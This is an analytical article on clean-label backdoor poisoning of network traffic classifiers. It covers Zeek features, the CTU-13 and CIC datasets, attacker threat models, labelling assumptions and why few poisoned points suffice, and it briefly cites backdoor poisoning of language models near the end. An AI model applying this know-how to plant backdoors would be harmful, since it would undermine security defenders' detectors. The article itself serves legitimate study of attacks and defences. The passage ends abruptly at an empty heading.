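# Clean-label backdoor poisoning of network traffic classifiers and the stealth of its triggers

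## Traffic classifiers and backdoors in their training data

A network traffic classifier is a program that assigns records of communication between computers to classes, such as malicious or benign. Organizations use these classifiers because their networks produce more traffic than analysts can read. Recent classifiers mostly learn from examples. The operator records traffic, labels it and fits a model to the labeled data. Every machine that communicates on the network contributes to the recording, including any machine that an attacker controls.

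*Poisoning* is tampering with the data a model learns from. One kind plants a *backdoor*, a learned association that makes the classifier give an output the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the *trigger*, is present, and behave normally otherwise. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels, so each poisoned example keeps whatever label the operator's procedure gives it. To attack a traffic classifier this way, the attacker mixes a pattern of connections into benign traffic, waits for the operator to train on it, and later sends malicious traffic that carries the same pattern. If the attack works, the classifier labels the malicious traffic benign. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) developed this attack for the logs of a widely used monitoring tool and tested it on three public datasets.

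### From packets to a log

Computers exchange data in packets, and a single web page can take dozens of them. The monitoring tool Zeek (formerly called Bro) groups packets into connections and writes one row per connection in a table called the connection log. Zeek's manual page on *conn.log* explains a real row from June 2020, in which a machine asked a web server for a page. The machine sent 6 packets carrying 77 bytes of content and received 4 packets carrying 295 bytes. The exchange used the TCP protocol, went to port 80, and lasted about a quarter of a second (a port is a number that identifies the service the sender wants, and 80 is the usual one for web pages). The 77 bytes were the text of the request, but the log records only how many bytes there were.

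Each row also has a connection state, one of thirteen Zeek codes for how the exchange began and ended. SF means the connection opened and closed normally, S0 means one side tried to connect and got no reply, and REJ means the other side refused. UDP has no connections, so Zeek treats the packets between one pair of machines and ports as a connection.

### From log rows to a data point

The classifiers in the main study do not judge single rows. Severi and colleagues cut time into 30-second windows and, within each window, put together all the connections that share an internal machine and a destination port. Each such group becomes one data point. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose one office computer makes four TCP connections to port 80 within half a minute, and nothing else:

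| Connection | External machine | State | Duration (s) | Packets sent | Packets received | Bytes sent | Bytes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | SF | 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 80 | 300 |
| 2 | A | SF | 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 500 | 9,000 |
| 3 | B | SF | 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 220 | 2,400 |
| 4 | C | S0 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | 5.0 | 27 | 23 | 800 | 11,700 |
| **Minimum** | | | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
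| **Maximum** | | | 3.0 | 10 | 12 | 500 | 9,000 |

The bottom three rows give fifteen features. Counts per protocol add three more (4 for TCP, 0 for UDP, 0 for ICMP), and counts per connection state add thirteen (3 for SF, 1 for S0, 0 for the rest). The last two are the number of distinct external machines, here 3, and of distinct destination ports, here 1. The four log rows are now a list of 33 numbers, which is all the classifier receives. Researchers call these numbers the *feature space* and the traffic itself the *problem space*.

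Different traffic can produce the same 33 numbers. A fifth connection to port 80 with 50 packets sent would raise the sum of packets sent from 27 to 77 and the maximum from 10 to 50. An attacker who can add traffic but not delete it can therefore raise the sum but never bring it below 27. The two counts of distinct values cover all of the machine's traffic in the window, whatever the port. If the office computer also looked up a name on port 53, the port count in the vector above would go from 1 to 2.

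Summarising traffic discards information but helps detection. In *On Designing Machine Learning Models for Malicious Network Traffic Classification* (2019), Talha Ongun and colleagues compared aggregated features with raw log fields on traffic from a botnet, a network of infected machines under remote command. The aggregated features did significantly better on every metric of interest. Results began to decline when the time window for aggregation exceeded 120 seconds, though the best length depends on the attack.

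### The two classifiers

The main study attacks two kinds of model. The first is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of threshold tests (are there more than two S0 connections? did the machine send more than 700 bytes?) that ends in a number. Gradient boosting builds many small trees one after another. At each round the training procedure works out in which direction the current score errs on each training point, fits a new tree to that correction, and adds a fraction of it to the total. After $M$ rounds the score of a data point $x$ is

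$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x),$$

where $F_0$ is the starting score, $h_m$ is the $m$-th tree and $\eta$ is the fraction. A further function turns the score into a probability that the point is malicious.

The second is a feed-forward neural network, which passes the feature vector $a_0$ through a series of layers. Layer $i$ computes $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function and training adjusts $w_i$ and $b_i$. The last layer outputs a probability for each class.

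Severi and colleagues chose these two because both are common in intrusion detection, and because security teams often prefer trees, which are easier to interpret. They were not trying to build the best possible detector. Retraining trees also takes little compute, and some defences depend on this.

### Three datasets, and why accuracy says little about them

The CTU-13 dataset gets most of the attention. Stratosphere Lab's *The CTU-13 Dataset* describes thirteen captures made at the Czech Technical University in 2011, each with a specific piece of malware running amid real university traffic. The main study uses the captures of a bot called Neris. In Stratosphere Lab's *CTU Malware Capture Botnet 42*, Neris sends spam, contacts a command server over the web and fakes clicks on advertisements. Stratosphere Lab's *CTU-Malware-Capture-Botnet-50* documents another capture minute by minute. The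 lab ran ten Windows XP machines clean for almost two hours, then infected them one at a time. Together they produced about 185,000 botnet flows (a flow is roughly a connection).

According to FKIE-CAD's *CTU-13*, an independent description of the dataset, the lab first labelled every flow as background, then relabelled flows from known, controlled machines as normal, and finally relabelled any flow to or from an infected machine as botnet. Severi and colleagues count roughly nine million connections in the Neris scenario, overwhelmingly benign. They trained on two of its three capture periods, tested on 85% of the third, and gave the remaining 15% to their simulated attacker.

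The traffic in CIC IDS 2018 comes from a simulation. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes a fictitious organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers on Amazon's cloud, where software agents or human operators generate benign traffic from statistical profiles of real users. On the botnet day, 2 March 2018, the dataset's makers infected ten machines with the malware packages Zeus and Ares and requested screenshots from them every 400 seconds. They labelled the traffic using the attack schedule, addresses, ports and protocols.

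The third dataset, ISCX 2016, contains no malware. It is the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *VPN-nonVPN dataset (ISCXVPN2016)*, whose makers created accounts for two users, "Alice" and "Bob", and ran one application at a time to make labelling easy. The main study uses the chat, file-transfer and video traffic in a scenario where a hypothetical company bans some applications. The attacker wants video to pass as a file transfer in one task and as chat in the other.

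How good are the classifiers before anyone attacks them? The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of points the model gets right, and on CTU-13 both models score 0.999. That number is nearly useless. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 test points are malicious. A "classifier" that answers benign every single time, and so never catches anything, has an accuracy of 0.99. Two other measures leave out the easy benign points. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of malicious points that raise an alarm. The F1 score combines them:

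$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The always-benign program detects no malicious traffic, so its F1 score is 0. On CTU-13, the boosted trees have a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.925, while the neural network has a precision of 0.971 and a recall of 0.887. At those rates, with the 1,000 hypothetical malicious points, the trees would miss 75 and raise about 4 false alarms, and the network would miss 113 and raise about 26. Accuracy would still round to 0.999 for both.

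| Task | Class the attacker wants | Accuracy, trees | Accuracy, network | F1, trees | F1, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 Neris | benign | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.959 | 0.927 |
| CIC IDS 2018 botnet | benign | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| ISCX 2016, file or video | file | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.719 |
| ISCX 2016, chat or video | chat | 0.936 | 0.947 | 0.901 | 0.919 |

The near-perfect scores on CIC IDS 2018 deserve some suspicion. FKIE-CAD's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018* warns that artefacts of the simulation make detection artificially easy. ISCX 2016 is small, and its file-or-video classifiers are mediocre even before any attack. CTU-13 is probably the closest of the three to a working network because it contains real campus traffic, but it was captured in 2011 on a network made up largely of Windows XP machines.

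### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

One way to get malicious traffic past a classifier is *evasion*, in which the attacker alters the traffic until the model misclassifies it, without changing the trained model. Evasion works, but as Severi and colleagues noted when they presented the study, the attacker has to find a separate alteration for each data point at the time of the attack.

*Availability poisoning* corrupts the training data to make the model worse in general. Early examples in network security were the "allergy attacks" on Autograph, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe in *BadNets*. Autograph learned attack signatures from live traffic, and an attacker could lead it to learn signatures that matched benign traffic. The weakness of such attacks is that people notice when a detector stops working.

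Backdoor poisoning leaves the model performing well on ordinary traffic, so the operator has no reason to look for a problem, and the attacker can reuse one trigger on many different inputs. In feature space, a trigger can be written as a list of features with a value for each, $T = \{(f_1, v_1), \ldots, (f_k, v_k)\}$, as *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) does for malware files. That attack overwrites the chosen features with the trigger's values, but with network traffic someone has to make connections that produce those values.

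Backdoors of this kind began with images. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector on pictures to which they had added a small sticker and a false label, and the model classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was comparable to that of a model without the backdoor. But anyone who looked through the training pictures could have spotted the false labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used correct labels and introduced the term "clean-label". Their attack makes the model misclassify one particular test image, and has no trigger that works on others. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, combined a trigger with correct labels, and found that adding the sticker to correctly labelled pictures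 was not enough. Even when they poisoned 25% of the pictures, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. A model that already recognises a bird by its shape can classify it without learning the sticker, so they distorted the poisoned pictures slightly to make them harder to recognise.

Research on intrusion detectors has since moved towards defence. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) try to remove the poisoned points before training. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) and *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) instead look for the backdoor in the trained model.

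### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe most experiments in this field. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training points that carry the trigger. For a training set $D$ with poisoned points $P$, it is

$$p = 100\% \cdot \frac{|P|}{|D|}.$$

The main study calculates the poisoning rate from data points, not connections, so one poisoned point may contain many connections. A low rate also corresponds to very different numbers of poisoned points in different datasets. In the chat-or-video task, 0.1% of the training set is a single point.

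The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test points that the poisoned model puts in the *target class*, the class the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues compute it over all test points from other classes. Severi and colleagues are stricter and keep only points that a clean model, trained on the same original data with the same random seed, had classified correctly. Call the clean model $f_c$, the poisoned one $f_p$ and the target class $t$, and write $x \oplus T$ for a point with the trigger added. Then

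$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in S : f_p(x \oplus T) = t\}|}{|S|},$$

where $S$ is a sample of test points whose true class is not $t$ and which $f_c$ classifies correctly. The restriction matters. The clean neural network already misses 11.3% of the malicious points in CTU-13, so without it a trigger that did nothing at all would score about 0.11. A still stricter test would also run the triggered points through the clean model, since adding connections might fool a model that nobody has poisoned. The samples are small, at 200 points for the two botnet datasets and 80 for ISCX 2016, and most of the published figures are averages over five runs.

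The third number is the *loss of F1 on clean data*, $\Delta F_1 = |F_1^p - F_1^c|$, which compares the poisoned model with a clean model trained the same way, using test points without the trigger. If the loss is small, the usual test on held-out traffic before deployment will not reveal the backdoor. Defenders also measure the *false positive rate*, the share of benign points that the model classifies as malicious. In the 2024 paper on defences, Severi and colleagues explain that security vendors set strict limits on this rate because a false alarm interferes with a client's normal work and usually needs prompt investigation. A defence that removes the backdoor but raises the false positive rate may therefore be impossible to deploy.

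## What the attacker controls and who assigns the labels

A clean-label attack depends on a person or program outside the attacker's control labelling the attacker's traffic benign. In their experiments, Severi and colleagues add the trigger to points already labelled benign and leave the label unchanged, so their success rates apply to cases where the poisoned traffic has received a benign label. Whether it would receive one on a working network depends on how the operator labels traffic.

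### The attacker in the main study

The attacker runs software on a machine inside the monitored network. The software can only add connections, so within a 30-second window it can raise a maximum or lower a minimum, but never the reverse. The new connections must also be possible, with a protocol that suits the port and packets of a permitted length.

The attacker has no access to the labels, the training code or the inside of the model, but does need to send triggered traffic again after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. Malware on a single internal machine gives the attacker both kinds of control.

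The study assumes the attacker has a sample of labelled connections that resemble the training data. In the experiments, this sample is the 15% set aside from the last capture period. The attacker may also be able to query the classifier, which is enough to estimate each feature's importance with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. Because queries cost money or risk discovery, the study also tests an attacker who has no access to the classifier and instead fits a decision tree to the sample to identify the important features.

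### Attackers with more control

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by six capabilities. Five are forms of control or access: training data, test data, the model, the source code, and queries. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, and it is what separates clean-label poisoning from the ordinary kind. Four attackers who might go after a traffic classifier compare as follows:

| Attacker | Training traffic | Labels | Training code and model | Way in |
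|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | Adds connections only | No control | No control | A machine on the monitored network |
| Label flipper | May leave it unchanged | Changes some | No control | The people or service that label the data |
| Publisher of a poisoned dataset | Adds, alters or deletes | Sets all of them | No control | The operator downloads the dataset |
| Supplier of a trained model | Full control | Full control | Full control | The operator deploys or fine-tunes the model |

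*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* assumes an attacker who can insert the trigger and flip the label. The attacker might upload a poisoned dataset to a hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, publish a fake copy of a real one, or bribe an annotation service. This concern is reasonable because good labelled traffic is scarce, and even a military defender may have to train on open data. Poisoning is technically easy for a dataset's publisher, who can pair any value with any label, but getting the right victim to download the dataset is hard.

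When Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors, they assumed that the attacker supplies the trained model. TrojanFlow, an attack on traffic classifiers, uses the same threat model. Severi and colleagues think this threat model is rapidly becoming obsolete in security. They had already argued this for malware detectors in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), which describes security companies as risk-averse firms that train in-house, or rent the hardware and keep control of the software.

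The assumption that the victim trains its own model looks wrong for industry as a whole. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Of these, 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. But only 13.7% of the participants worked for cybersecurity companies, and traffic classifiers are an unusual case. Severi and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on defences that fine-tuning is not well defined for boosted trees. Models also do not transfer reliably between networks, because behaviour that is anomalous in one may be normal in another, as Apruzzese, Laskov and Tastemirova (2022) explain in *SoK*, a review of labelling in threat detection. An operator therefore has good reasons to train on its own traffic, and the main study's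 attacker is the kind who can exploit that.

### Where the labels come from

The clean-label assumption entered security through work on malware files, where it fits well. Security companies get files from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit them. The platforms label each file by running a pool of antivirus engines on it. The 2020 malware paper argues that an attacker can submit any file but cannot control a whole pool of independent engines. Vassilev and colleagues give the same example when they call clean-label poisoning a realistic threat model.

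Network traffic has no equally standard labelling procedure, and most of the published evidence concerns research datasets. *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021) reports that the most widely accepted method is to build a controlled network and use knowledge of it to label the traffic automatically, and that experts still label much traffic by hand. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes labelling by hand, with external tools, and by matching timestamps against a schedule of attacks.

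Real attackers do not give operators such a schedule, so operators must get labels from tools, outside intelligence and people. *ESAFE* (2021), a system for finding intrusions in enterprise logs, started from known signatures and heuristic rules and generalised them, which produced more false positives. It also reports that "normal" data is hard to label because network traffic is so noisy. *A Simple and Agile Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) combines intelligence feeds, automated sandboxes and human labels for security models in general, and describes the constant need for fresh labels as by far the hardest part of deploying them.

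Experts can review very little of the data. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an estimate that an entire company can label only 80 malware samples a day. Experts therefore tend to review samples that are already under suspicion. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that detects attacks on language models and automatically puts detections and borderline cases at the front of the queue for human review. If traffic operators do something similar, traffic that raises no suspicion is labeled benign by default.

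An attacker could get benign-labelled traffic into the training set through that default. Suppose malware sits undetected on an office computer. The user browses the web, and within the same 30 seconds the malware opens the trigger's connections to the same port, so both sets of connections end up in one data point. If nothing raises an alarm, the operator stores the point as benign. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a traffic sample is legitimate only if both ends of the communication are clean, and that an operator who labels everything from a secretly compromised machine as benign is open to poisoning.

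One machine might be enough to poison the training set. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a training set of one million points would contain 1,000 poisoned points. A machine that adds the trigger to one point in every 30-second window would produce them in 8 hours and 20 minutes.

In the application-classification tasks, the attacker may not need to break into anything, because an employee who wants to use a banned video service already controls a computer on the company network.

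### Would the poisoned points stay benign?

The basic trigger consists of connections copied from malicious traffic, selected because they come close to feature values near the top of the range for malicious points. This creates a difficulty for the attacker, who needs a labeller to look at a piece of botnet traffic and call it benign.

The assumption holds most easily when labels go by machine, as they do in CTU-13. Had some other computer on the campus repeated the bot's connections to an outside server, those flows would have stayed in the background class. Once a machine is on the list of infected hosts, the opposite happens and all of its traffic becomes malicious, including the poison. (Apruzzese and colleagues consider this an error too, since infected machines also produce legitimate traffic.)

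So the attacker has to stay undiscovered until the model is trained. Guerra and colleagues point out that labelling, unlike live detection, has no deadline. An operator who finds the infection two weeks later can still relabel that machine's history if the model has not been trained yet. Waiting a while before training on new traffic is an easy precaution, though it only helps if someone finds the malware during the wait.

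A blocklist is a weak check because it flags connections by their remote address, and the 33 features include no addresses. An exact copy of a bot's connections would include those to its command server, which the operator would label malicious once the server appeared on a list. But the backdoor does not depend on contacting that server.

A labeller that inspects content would catch an exact copy of the bot's traffic if it had a signature for the bot's commands or spam. But the classifier's features again record less than the labeller checks, since different content of the same length gives the same data point. Encryption also hides the content from the labeller. Apruzzese and colleagues consider full packet captures unusable for detection when the traffic is encrypted, and add that encryption makes it impossible to verify what a packet was. An operator should therefore not count on content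 inspection to catch every set of connections with the same totals as the bot's.

Labels based on behaviour are a much bigger problem for the attacker, because they depend on the same quantities that the trigger changes. A heuristic rule might flag a burst of failed connections. Or the operator might use *pseudo-labelling*, in which the existing model labels new traffic and the next model trains on those labels, often only on the confident ones. The trigger's values are typical of malicious traffic, so the existing model may well classify the poisoned point as malicious. The next model would then train on the trigger with a malicious label, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

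If the existing model is merely unsure, *active learning* threatens the attacker because it sends the lowest-confidence points to a human expert. It is also possible that a large benign point with a few extra connections still looks benign overall. A simple experiment would settle this by running a clean model over the poisoned training points and counting how many it classifies as benign. The less conspicuous triggers in the main study do not avoid the problem, because they keep the values of the selected features and change only the rest.

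An expert with the full packets and plenty of time would probably recognise copied botnet traffic, but a connection log shows only ports, durations and byte counts. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) argues that labelling requires a deep understanding of the process that generated the traffic, and a log gives little of that. *LMDG* (2025) labels records by tracing them to the tree of processes that an attack started on the machine. In principle, this could distinguish the malware's connections from the browser's, even within one window. However, the method relies on the system that automatically launches the attacks, so it suits building datasets better than monitoring a live network.

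The clean-label assumption is plausible if the operator labels traffic as malicious when it comes from known infected hosts or matches a blocklist, and treats the rest as benign, but it is doubtful if the operator labels with behavioural rules or an earlier version of the classifier. Many operators probably combine these methods, in which case a suspicious verdict from any one of them may be enough to make a poisoned point useless to the attacker.

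### What the attacker has to know

Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker "gray-box" if they know the features and hold similar data but lack full knowledge of the system. Researchers commonly assume this kind of attacker, though some parts of the assumption are more plausible than others.

Query access is the easiest assumption to drop. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said that outsiders could not query their model at all, and an intrusion detector that reports only to the security team gives an attacker little feedback. But the attack does not depend on queries, since the feature-selection method that was most successful on average on CTU-13 needs none.

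Knowledge of the features matters more. Severi and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that the attacker knows the representation the victim uses. Zeek's log format is public, and sums and counts over a time window are standard, but the operator chooses the window length and the grouping. Suppose the attacker plans for 30-second windows and designs a trigger that sends 300 extra packets, evenly spread over 25 seconds. If the operator uses 10-second windows, no data point would receive more than 120 of them. The attack might still partly work, because the connections would leave some pattern in both the training data and the later malicious traffic, but it would no longer be the pattern the attacker selected.

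The most generous assumption is that the attacker has a sample of similar data. The study calls this sample small, which is true relative to the test set. But if the three Neris captures had equal shares of the roughly nine million connections, 15% of one capture would be about 450,000 labelled connections from the victim's own network and the same capture period as the test data. Malware on one computer can record that computer's traffic, but this is very different from a random sample of a whole university's traffic. A public dataset would be a poor substitute, as a bought model would be, because every network is different.

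The malicious part of the sample is easy to get because the attacker's own software generates it, and the basic trigger comes from that part. The attacker needs benign traffic mainly to work out which features separate the two classes, and a much smaller or less representative sample might be enough for that. Repeating the attack with a sample from a different network would show how much it depends on the 15%.

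### How realistic is the threat?

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews with 28 organisations in which poisoning was the largest concern among attacks on machine learning. In the paper's own survey of 139 practitioners, those from IT security companies rated backdoors as significantly more relevant than the other participants did.

Two of the 139 participants described a case of poisoning. One account was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The clean-label threat model rules out such attacks on labels by the people who assign them. Another participant recalled that an over-represented malware family made a new model worse than the last one, but this was caused by a badly configured filter, not an attacker. Among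 participants who considered poisoning irrelevant, the most common reason, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders could not access the data.

In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of participants said their training data was not accessible to third parties, and 6.6% said it was. Only 4.7% reported outside access to both training data and test inputs, which a backdoor requires. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often overstates what attackers can do. Of 32 backdoor papers covered by an earlier review, 20 had tampered with 10 to 30% of the training data. This criticism applies much less to the main study, which reports successful attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and below.

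I would be wrong to read the 4.7% as the share of vulnerable traffic classifiers, however.

The survey asked about access to the training data itself. An operator who trains on recorded traffic could truthfully answer that no outsider can open the dataset, even though a compromised machine keeps adding traffic to it. The true share is therefore probably higher for this kind of classifier, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

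Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, but they also list cases where it happened. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to make the service misclassify it. None of these systems classified network traffic, but the attackers relied on the fact that they all kept learning from new data after release.

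Traffic classifiers also need new data, because networks and attacks change. Guerra and colleagues warn that labelled traffic datasets quickly become obsolete. The closest parallel in the NIST taxonomy is the attack detector in an industrial plant. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its sensor readings drift. An attacker can use the retraining to make corrupted readings look normal. Against a traffic classifier, the attacker would have to remain undiscovered from the first poisoned connection until the operator has labelled the data, trained a new model and deployed it. An attacker who already has malware inside the network and wants to use it soon may find evasion quicker.

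## Why a small number of poisoned points can be enough

A classifier's prediction for a given input depends mostly on the training points that resemble it. If there are few of these, adding a hundred similar poisoned points can change the prediction, even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

### The density argument

Severi and colleagues give this reasoning in their 2020 paper on malware files. An attacker who fixes the values of a few features puts all the poisoned points in one small part of feature space, where they form a dense patch with benign labels. Training pushes the decision boundary (the surface between benign and malicious predictions) to fit that patch. Nearby ordinary training points and the features the attacker does not control counteract this push. The boundary can still move if the patch is dense enough, its surroundings are sparse enough, or the model had little confidence there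 to begin with.

The attacker can add more poisoned points or choose a better place for them. The 2020 paper proposes two strategies for choosing the place. The first is to find a region near the decision boundary where the model is unsure, so that a modest number of benign labels outweighs the weak evidence already there. The second is to pick a region that already leans benign, where ordinary benign points supply much of the evidence needed.

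The attack on traffic classifiers doesn't fit either strategy neatly. It takes its trigger values from around the 95th percentile of the malicious class, which isn't a benign region. It probably works because few malicious training points have such high values on all the chosen features at once.

Some direct evidence for the patch comes from a 2024 paper on defences, in which Severi and colleagues grouped the benign-labelled points of a poisoned CTU-13 training set by their values on the most important features. In one experiment, with about 700 groups, the poisoned points formed their own group. A model trained on the largest group and the malicious points assigned a low probability to the poisoned group's benign label. Adding other clean groups to the training data one at a time barely changed that probability, but adding the poisoned group did change it. This is what the density argument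 predicts, and it suggests that pseudo-labelling could expose the poisoned points.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical training set of 100,000 points, 1,000 are malicious. Fifty of the malicious points, and none of the benign ones, have a very high value on one feature, such as the largest number of packets sent in a single connection.

Suppose the model has to give every point in this region the same probability $q$ of being malicious. If the region holds $m$ malicious and $b$ benign points, training with the usual log loss minimises

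$$-m \ln q - b \ln (1-q),$$

and the minimum is at $q = m/(m+b)$, the malicious share of the region. The model's answer changes to benign once $b$ exceeds $m$. The attacker now adds the trigger to some benign points, which moves them into the region:

| Features the trigger fixes | Malicious points in the region | Poisoned points | Poisoning rate | Benign share of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
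| 1 | 50 | 30 | 0.03% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 5 | 30 | 0.03% | 86% |

Thirty poisoned points are too few when the trigger fixes one feature. If the trigger fixes eight features and only 5 malicious points match all of them, 30 is more than enough, because even 6 poisoned points would outnumber the malicious ones.

Adding features to a trigger can quickly leave no existing points that match it. In the malware experiments of Severi and colleagues, when they chose the trigger's value for each feature separately, no existing file matched after just three or four features. Traffic features are more strongly correlated (a connection with many packets raises both the maximum and the sum), so a few malicious points may well match all eight features.

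### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission from this explanation is that malware keeps its other features when the trigger is added. The model could learn to treat the trigger as a sign of benign traffic only when the other features also look benign, in which case the trigger would not help malware evade detection.

The 2024 paper gives 1,152 features for CTU-13, so an eight-feature trigger leaves more than 1,100 of them unchanged. The main study's feature list comes to 33 numbers for one port, so the larger count probably comes from keeping separate statistics for each port.

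For a rough calculation, take the last row of the table, where the odds that a point in the region is malicious are 5 to 30. Suppose a piece of malware has other features that are 20 times as common in malicious traffic as in benign traffic, and that the model treats them as independent evidence. The odds become 100 to 30, and the model's estimated probability of malice rises to 77%. To bring it below 50%, the attacker would need more than 100 poisoned points in total, rather than the 6 that seemed enough.

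In the malware experiments, a neural network trained on data that was 1% poisoned still recognised about 5% of triggered malware when the trigger fixed 32 features, but under 1% when it fixed 128. The attack's success against this network depended more on trigger size than on the number of poisoned points.

A model may not learn the trigger if the rest of the poisoned point already looks benign, because it can classify the point correctly without it. Turner and colleagues ran into this problem with their pictures of birds. The traffic attack partly avoids it by placing the trigger in features that the model relies on to recognise malicious traffic. High values of these features push the score towards malicious, so the poisoned points, which are labelled benign, cause errors that training has to correct. Training might correct them by changing how the model uses the trigger's features or by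 giving more weight to the other features. We cannot predict which will happen by counting the points in a region.

The example also assumes that the model can isolate the trigger in a box-shaped region of feature space. The boosted trees in *On Designing Machine Learning Models for Malicious Network Traffic Classification* had a maximum depth of 3, so no path through a single tree tested more than three features. Such trees can isolate an eight-feature region only roughly, by adding up many partial tests. The trigger's feature values also vary from one poisoned point to the next, because its connections add to the traffic the machine was already sending.

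The density argument doesn't explain why, on CTU-13, the attack's success against boosted trees was somewhat lower with 5% of the points poisoned than with 1%.

### Why percentages mislead

The 100 poisoned points in the example made up 0.1% of the training set, but there were twice as many of them as malicious points in the region. The poisoning rate doesn't show this because it is a fraction of the whole training set, and nearly all of that set is benign and far from the trigger.

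The size of 0.1% of the real CTU-13 training set can only be estimated, because Severi and colleagues call its classes "extremely imbalanced" but give no counts after aggregation. The best substitute is *On Designing Machine Learning Models for Malicious Network Traffic Classification*, which shares two authors with the main study and uses the same three Neris captures and 30-second windows. It reports 569, 407 and 2,893 malicious points in the three captures, against 76,614, 54,675 and 62,970 background points. *FENCE* (2019), which describes an evasion attack on a similar classifier, reports 3,869 malicious and 194,259 benign points, which match the totals for the three captures.

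The table shows each pair of captures that the main study could have trained on, the 2020 paper's malware files (the EMBER dataset), and the chat-or-video task. The chat-or-video task has about 1,000 points, since 0.1% of it is a single point.

| Training set | All points | Malicious points | 0.1% of all points | 1% of all points | 1% of all points, relative to the malicious class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
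| CTU-13, captures 1 and 2 | 132,265 | 976 | 132 | 1,323 | 136% |
| CTU-13, captures 1 and 3 | 143,046 | 3,462 | 143 | 1,430 | 41% |
| CTU-13, captures 2 and 3 | 120,945 | 3,300 | 121 | 1,209 | 37% |
| EMBER malware files | 600,000 | 300,000 | 600 | 6,000 | 2% |
| ISCX 2016, chat or video | about 1,000 | none | 1 | about 10 | – |

The first row is the most likely match, because the main study held out the last capture for testing and its clean classifiers miss about as much of the malicious traffic as the 2019 paper's did on capture 3. If so, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the training data contains more poisoned points than malicious ones. Even at 0.1%, there are 14% as many poisoned points as malicious ones.

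These counts are estimates. The 2019 paper uses one data point per machine and window, with the features for all ports concatenated into one vector. The 1,152 features suggest that the later work may do the same, in which case the counts should be about right. If each port gets its own data point, as the main study's description implies, the true counts are higher and the ratio between the classes may differ.

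Only the malicious training points near the trigger counteract the poison, so the size of the whole malicious class isn't decisive either. In EMBER, the training set held 50 malicious files for every poisoned one, yet the best attack with an eight-feature trigger and 6,000 poisoned files left a boosted-tree model recognising less than 3% of triggered malware.

Recording more benign traffic is therefore a poor defence. Suppose the operator in the invented example collects ten times as much benign traffic, but no new malicious traffic, and the region still contains no natural benign points. The same 100 poisoned points still make the region 67% benign, while the poisoning rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. The attack is no harder, even though the lower rate makes it look more impressive. The same caution applies to the 0.001% in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion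 Detection*, which would be 10 flows in a training set of one million and 100 in a set of ten million. More malicious examples would help the defender only if they resembled the trigger.

Experiments on language models also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though the larger models trained on far more clean text; 100 documents were not enough. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on one small language model, with varying amounts of clean and poisoned data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. The two thresholds differ too much for either to be a useful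 guess for traffic classifiers.

### How many points does theory require?

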